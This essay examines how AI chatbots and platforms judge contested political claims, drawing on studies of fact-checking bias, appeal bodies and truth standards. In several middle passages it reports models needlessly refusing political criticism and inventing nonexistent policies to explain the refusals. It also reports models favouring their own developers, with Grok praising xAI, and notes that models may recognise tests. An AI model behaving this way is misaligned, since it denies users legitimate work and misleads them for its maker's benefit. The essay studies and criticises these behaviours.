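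People need help recognising true claims as well as false ones. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 67 experimental papers that found people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Warnings about misinformation can make this worse by lowering trust in accurate reports too. Grok can tell a doubtful reader that a post is accurate, whereas X doesn't display Community Notes that confirm a post. In the sample from early 2026, volunteers had written 2,981 such notes for posts that people had asked Grok about, and X had displayed none of them.

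### Why one party gets more corrections

A fact-checker that applies a neutral rule will correct one party more often if that party's supporters post more false claims. Suppose supporters of two parties each post 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false for the first party and 100 for the second. If the checker catches 80% of the false claims on both sides and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it will flag 200 claims from the first party's supporters and 125 from the second's.

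| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 40 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 200 | 125 |

The checker treats everyone alike, but the first party still gets 60% more flags, even though slightly fewer of its true claims are flagged than the other party's. Its supporters would see only the totals, so they might reasonably suspect bias.

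Something like this seems to happen on X. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Both Democrats and Republicans were also more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts, so partisan complaints from Democrats can't explain all the extra requests. Grok's owner supports Republicans, which makes its pattern of verdicts harder to blame on a left-wing company.

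But a bot could still have picked up a bias from news sources or fact-checkers. In *Nature* in 2024, Mosleh, Yang, Zaman, Pennycook and Rand tried to avoid this problem with judges whom conservatives had less reason to reject. They studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

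The researchers identified low-quality sites using ratings from experts, from a group of ordinary people with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and from Republicans alone. By every standard, the pro-Trump users shared more low-quality links. The same pattern appeared in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. A platform that punished people for sharing sites that Republicans themselves distrusted would still have punished more Republicans.

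This is strong evidence that unequal penalties don't prove bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased. The researchers couldn't see why Twitter suspended each account, and some of the accounts may have been bots or spammers. The raters also judged whole websites rather than individual posts. Unreliable sites sometimes publish true stories, and people may rate a small site poorly just because they have never heard of it.

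A direct test for bias would compare a checker's error rates for each party instead of its total flags. If the checker wrongly flagged 5% of one party's true posts and 10% of the other's, it would be treating the second party unfairly, whichever party got more flags overall. Measuring this requires knowing which posts are true, by a standard that both parties accept. A politically balanced panel could provide that standard for many ordinary claims. But the panel would probably split along party lines on whether fraud decided the 2020 election, even though the evidence clearly shows that fraud did not decide it.

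## Which objections to truth laws apply to AI models

Greater accuracy would not settle whether AI companies should judge political claims at all. Indian judges struck down the government's fact-check unit without having seen it make a mistake, partly because it would rule on claims about the government, its own employer. Whether objections like this count against an AI model depends on what the model does, because answering a question, labelling a post and removing a post affect people differently.

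### Why AI models might be different

Someone who dislikes one chatbot's answers can open another in a minute, while a Kenyan blogger can't choose a different criminal code. Models also differ in what they will write. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, Meta's review body, asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers, while Claude, Llama and DeepSeek were among the models that refused more often to criticise repressive governments.

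An AI model's answer also doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A user who reads that fraud did not decide the 2020 election can still post that it did without facing a fine or arrest. The user can also argue with the model, ask for its evidence or ignore it.

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a company can't violate it by giving a one-sided answer. Companies also have speech rights. The Supreme Court has said the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about which posts to show, but it is less clear whether the amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If the First Amendment protects chatbots' answers, a law setting the standard of truth for AI companies would face much the same objections as one setting it for newspapers.

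### Why they might not be

More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies make the most popular models. Many apps also run on the same models, so a user who switches apps may get the same answers.

Users can't easily see what an answer leaves out. If a model summarises a senator's career and omits a bribery conviction, the summary still looks complete. A misinformation law is easier to notice because a government has to publish it before people can obey it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls this one of law's "accidental virtues". Kenya's bloggers, for example, could read the sections they challenged in court. Another such virtue is that people can break a law openly and invite others to join them. A model's default answer works just as well if nobody knows why the model gives it, and users have nothing to disobey.

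Elections and courts don't normally review an AI model's defaults either. A person can sue if an answer defames them, as the radio host Mark Walters did when OpenAI's model falsely accused him of embezzlement. He lost in 2025. But an answer that misstates the evidence on school closures doesn't defame anyone. The FTC's proposed policy might let a regulator examine some defaults, but this would again give a role to an official with views about the truth.

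### Who gave the companies the right?

Lazar asks three questions about anyone who holds power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. AI companies mostly work on the first, by trying to improve their models' answers. Like a dictator who governs wisely, a company could be accurate and well-meaning and still fail on the other two.

Lazar objects to the claim that users gave the company the right when they chose its product. Staying with a company shows consent only if there is a reasonable alternative; otherwise every bad company could excuse itself by pointing to other bad companies. One person also can't consent on behalf of everyone else affected. His main example is sharing data, but the argument also applies to elections, since a voter who never uses a chatbot still lives under the government that chatbot users help choose.

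It is less clear that a chatbot governs anyone. Lazar applies his strictest standards to governing, which he defines as setting and enforcing the rules of an institution or community, rather than to mere influence, such as advertising. A model that removes posts is plainly enforcing rules between people, but one that answers a question about vaccines seems closer to an influential encyclopedia. Lazar does count a chatbot's refusals as decisions about governing, and he argues that small effects on many individuals can add up to a great deal of power. The scale of these companies therefore matters even if no single answer has much effect.

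His own remedy is democratic procedures, because he thinks the right to govern has to come from the people governed. Democratic approval would give an arbiter of truth that right, but it can also make the arbiter less impartial. Elected parliaments passed several of the misinformation laws that critics object to most, and the officials who applied them had an interest in the verdicts. A court or commission that politicians can't dismiss avoids some of this problem, but it would usually have authority in only one country, while a chatbot may serve people in a hundred.

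*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) adds a requirement that companies could meet sooner. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power have the right to decide and are following proper rules. For this, citizens need to know which rules the company applied, what evidence it allowed, whether it treated similar cases alike and who was responsible. They don't need an account of every calculation inside a model.

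One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that doctors can't explain over one they can explain but that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because trials can measure whether a drug works, and doctors usually want what their patients want. His reply suggests that users need an explanation more when an AI model says whether closing schools was worth it than when it gives a polling date, which anyone can check against an official list.

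### The objections one by one

The table shows how strongly each objection to misinformation laws applies to a model in each of its three roles.

| Objection | Answering questions | Labelling posts | Removing or ranking posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rules | Weak: users have nothing to obey | Fairly strong: authors can't predict a label | Strong |
| Interested judge | Strong on the company's own affairs | Strong on the company's own affairs | Strong, and harder to notice |
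| Coercion | Very weak | Weak: the post stays up | Fairly strong, though without fines or prison |
| Over-removal | Applies to needless refusals | Applies to needless warnings | Strong |
| Changing expert views | Fairly strong, though a company can update answers | Strong if old labels stay | Strong: a restored post has lost its audience |
| No appeal | Strong: users can only complain to the company | Weaker in the EU | Weaker in the EU |

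A chatbot's vague rules give the company a lot of discretion, though they don't frighten users into silence as a vague criminal law can. Users also can't reliably learn the rules by asking the chatbot. The Oversight Board found models that cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked for material against Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. The same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles, and as far as the Board could tell, the policy did not exist.

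*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) provides direct evidence that models can be interested judges. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 different ways, such as whether one was a reason to regulate the company, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. They then checked whether each company's models gave more favourable answers about their own maker than would be expected from their answers about other companies and from other models' answers about the same stories.

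Models from four companies favoured their own developers. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no sign of favouritism. In one case, the researchers gave Grok, xAI's model, a blog post about its habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions and asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. Grok answered that no changes were needed and praised xAI's transparency.

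These effects are small, and a user could not detect them from one conversation, because any single lenient answer might be a fair reading of the story. The newest models from all four companies showed the least favouritism, which could mean the problem is shrinking or newer models are better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies intended the favouritism. A model might also pick up a flattering view of its maker from employees' writing in its training data. Unlike India's fact-check unit, an AI company has no direct stake in most of the political claims it judges, but it does have a stake in questions about AI regulation, its rivals and any politician who might regulate it.

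An AI model's answer doesn't coerce anyone, but governments may influence which answers people get. The ten models in the Oversight Board's test refused 34% of requests for material criticising governments and leaders in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that don't. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king when it refused, even though the Board sent the requests from Australia, where the ban has no force. The Board calls this possible "censorship-by-proxy", though it couldn't establish the cause. The companies may have restricted the models deliberately, or the models may have learned caution from their training data. When models advised against protesting, they often mentioned the danger to protesters. That advice is sensible for someone in Saudi Arabia, but less useful to a Saudi exile in Australia.

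In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), the First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert compares this finding with the FTC's concern about ideological distortion. He calls the FTC's premise speculative and says the Board found a real problem.

Needless refusals are a chatbot's version of over-removal. A company gains little when its chatbot writes one more protest flyer, and the flyer could lead to an embarrassing headline, so the company has a reason to make the chatbot too cautious even without the threat of a fine. A needless refusal does less harm than a deleted post, because the user can try another model, while an author can't move an audience to another platform.

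When expert views change, each role has a different problem. A company can update a chatbot's answers within days, but people who read the old answer don't find out, and nobody else could have corrected it because the conversation was private. A wrong label is public, so others can dispute it, but it may stay on the post long after the evidence changes. Restoring a deleted post months later does little for its author if the debate is over.

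### What appeal bodies have achieved

Social media companies have had outside appeal bodies for several years. The best known is the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. It reviews selected appeals, and Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* notes that its rulings on individual posts bind Meta but its wider recommendations do not. Sometimes Meta reverses a decision as soon as the Board selects the case, and the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* has a separate category for these cases. Outside attention evidently makes Meta reconsider its decisions, but only in the few cases the Board selects.

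Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), but a response doesn't necessarily mean that Meta changed anything. In the report's appendix, Meta sorted 89 recommendations by status and listed 21 as complete and 49 as in progress.

Lazar thinks that the Board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no right to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. The Board has shown some independence, since its test of AI models reflected badly on Meta's Llama, but Meta's users had no say in setting up the Board.

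The EU's dispute bodies have a better claim to authority, because an elected parliament helped pass the law that created them, but they have less power. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about six social media platforms between April 2025 and March 2026 and made about 10,300 decisions. In 72% of those decisions, it ruled for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content. When it did review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People mainly appeal when they think they have a case, so this doesn't mean platforms are wrong about most posts.

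The misinformation cases don't show much over-removal. The centre upheld all 12 removals it reviewed and overturned 96 of 310 decisions to leave a post up. Twelve cases are too few to prove anything about removals, but their small share of the cases suggests that users who complain about misinformation mostly want more of it taken down.

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own rules, so it can sometimes avoid ruling on the truth. In March 2026 it considered a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about Russian missiles. The video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content because it misused a trusted news source, so the centre didn't have to investigate what it said about the missiles. TikTok had not removed the video by mid-April. The centre's non-binding decisions took an average of 65 days, which is too slow to deal with an election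 rumour.

An appeal body for chatbots could work in the same way and check answers against the company's published rules. It could do this for a rule like "don't take sides on abortion" without deciding what was true, but it couldn't for a rule like "be accurate". It would also get fewer useful complaints. The author of a deleted post knows that it was removed, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to appeal, and a person the answer describes wrongly may never see it.

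### Three claims under four standards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether each of these claims is true:

- Fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. The evidence has settled this, but the parties disagree.
- The virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Experts disagree.
- Closing schools during the pandemic did more harm than good. This mixes facts with values.

The table gives a plausible answer under each standard in its pure form. Real companies combine them.

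| Standard | Election fraud | Laboratory origin | School closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official ruling | "No" in December 2020, "yes" if the current president decides | "Yes" in the United States, "no" in China | Whatever the government concluded about its own policy |
| Expert evidence | "No. Recounts, audits and court cases found no fraud large enough to change the result." | "Unknown. Here is the evidence for each origin and how strong it is." | "Here are the estimates of lost learning and prevented infections. How to weigh them is up to you." |
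| Even-handedness | The best case for each side, at equal length | The best case for each side, at equal length | The best case for each side, at equal length |
| Bridging | Probably no verdict, only points that both parties accept, such as that Congress certified Joe Biden's victory | Probably no verdict until both parties accept one | An answer that people on both sides consider fair |

If an AI model followed official rulings on election fraud, its answer could change with the government. In December 2020 Attorney General William Barr said that the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. Donald Trump, who is president again, still says he won. Anyone who expects the same facts to get the same answer then and now could object. Under the evidence standard, people who believe the election was stolen would object, but the model would cite specific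 recounts and court cases that they could dispute. Strict even-handedness would be unfair to the election workers accused of fraud, because it would present a baseless accusation as one side of a debate. Under bridging, the user would ask a question with a known answer and not get it.

Official rulings on the laboratory origin would also differ between countries. A White House web page has presented a laboratory leak as the true origin since April 2025, and China's government rejects this. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization leaned towards an animal origin but kept every hypothesis open, partly because China had not shared the data the group requested. An evidence-based answer would report both the leaning and the doubt, and people on either side who consider the question closed would object. Even-handedness does fairly well here, though scientists who favour an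 animal origin could complain that giving both theories equal space hides the leaning. A less obvious weakness of bridging is that it could lead an AI to endorse a leak without any new evidence, if most Republicans and Democrats came to believe in one.

Parents could object to an official ruling on school closures because the government would be judging its own policy. They could also object to an expert verdict, because part of the question is about values, and even-handedness or bridging suits that part better.

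There is good evidence that bridging works on questions of value. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive policies. Answers with a short paragraph for each side most often came closest to this ideal, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Raters' approval of these answers was, on average, less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side.

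Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual disputes. For instance, they asked about carbon taxes but not about whether the climate is changing. Their result therefore supports giving balanced answers about what to do, but not compromising between competing factual claims.

A sensible model would use expert evidence for the election, expert evidence with stated uncertainty for the virus, and a mixture for the schools. But someone has to sort the claims first, and that person has much of the power of an official judge of truth. When Facebook removed posts calling the virus man-made in early 2021, it treated an open question as settled. A politician who denies an election result wants companies to treat a settled question as open. A company can reduce both risks by considering whether people who have studied the evidence disagree, rather than whether the parties do, but it still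 has to choose those people.

### What companies could do

Since sorting claims matters so much, companies should publish their rules for it, with worked examples. Users could then predict how a model will treat a new dispute, and critics could point to inconsistencies. Lazar calls Anthropic's publication of its constitution a positive step, but notes that outsiders still can't see how Claude applies it. Even when the rules are published, the company alone still writes them.

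Citing sources lets a user check an answer without trusting the company. A user who distrusts one newspaper can see that the answer relied on it and look elsewhere. But citations don't reveal which sources the model left out, so they do little about one-sided selection.

Stating uncertainty helps most when expert views may change. A model that says "The evidence is thin, and a large trial is under way" will not have been wrong if the trial gives a surprising result. But the company still decides which questions the model presents as uncertain, and could have it express doubt to avoid offending a powerful party.

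A correction log would record when and why a company changed how its model answers a contested question. To keep one, the company would have to put the same questions to every new version and publish the results. Grok's users could have learned from a log about the answer that changed overnight after Musk complained. But the log would not have stopped him from changing it, and people who had read the earlier answer might never look at the log.

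Companies could also disclose two things that users can't see for themselves. Finke and Casper suggest training models to disclose their conflict of interest when discussing the companies that made them. Claude already does this occasionally. The disclosure warns the user but doesn't remove the bias. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. Since models invent reasons for their refusals, companies should base that notice on their own records. The notice wouldn't cover any caution that a model learned from its training data without anyone deciding that it should.

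An independent appeal body would address the problem of the interested judge better than any of these measures, if it could bind the company and choose its own cases. It should take complaints both from users and from people described in answers. It should also test answers itself, because most wrong answers will never produce a complaint. If the company appointed its members, the body would have the same problem of authority as the Oversight Board. If a government appointed them, a president who disputed an election result might choose the people who decide what chatbots tell voters about it.
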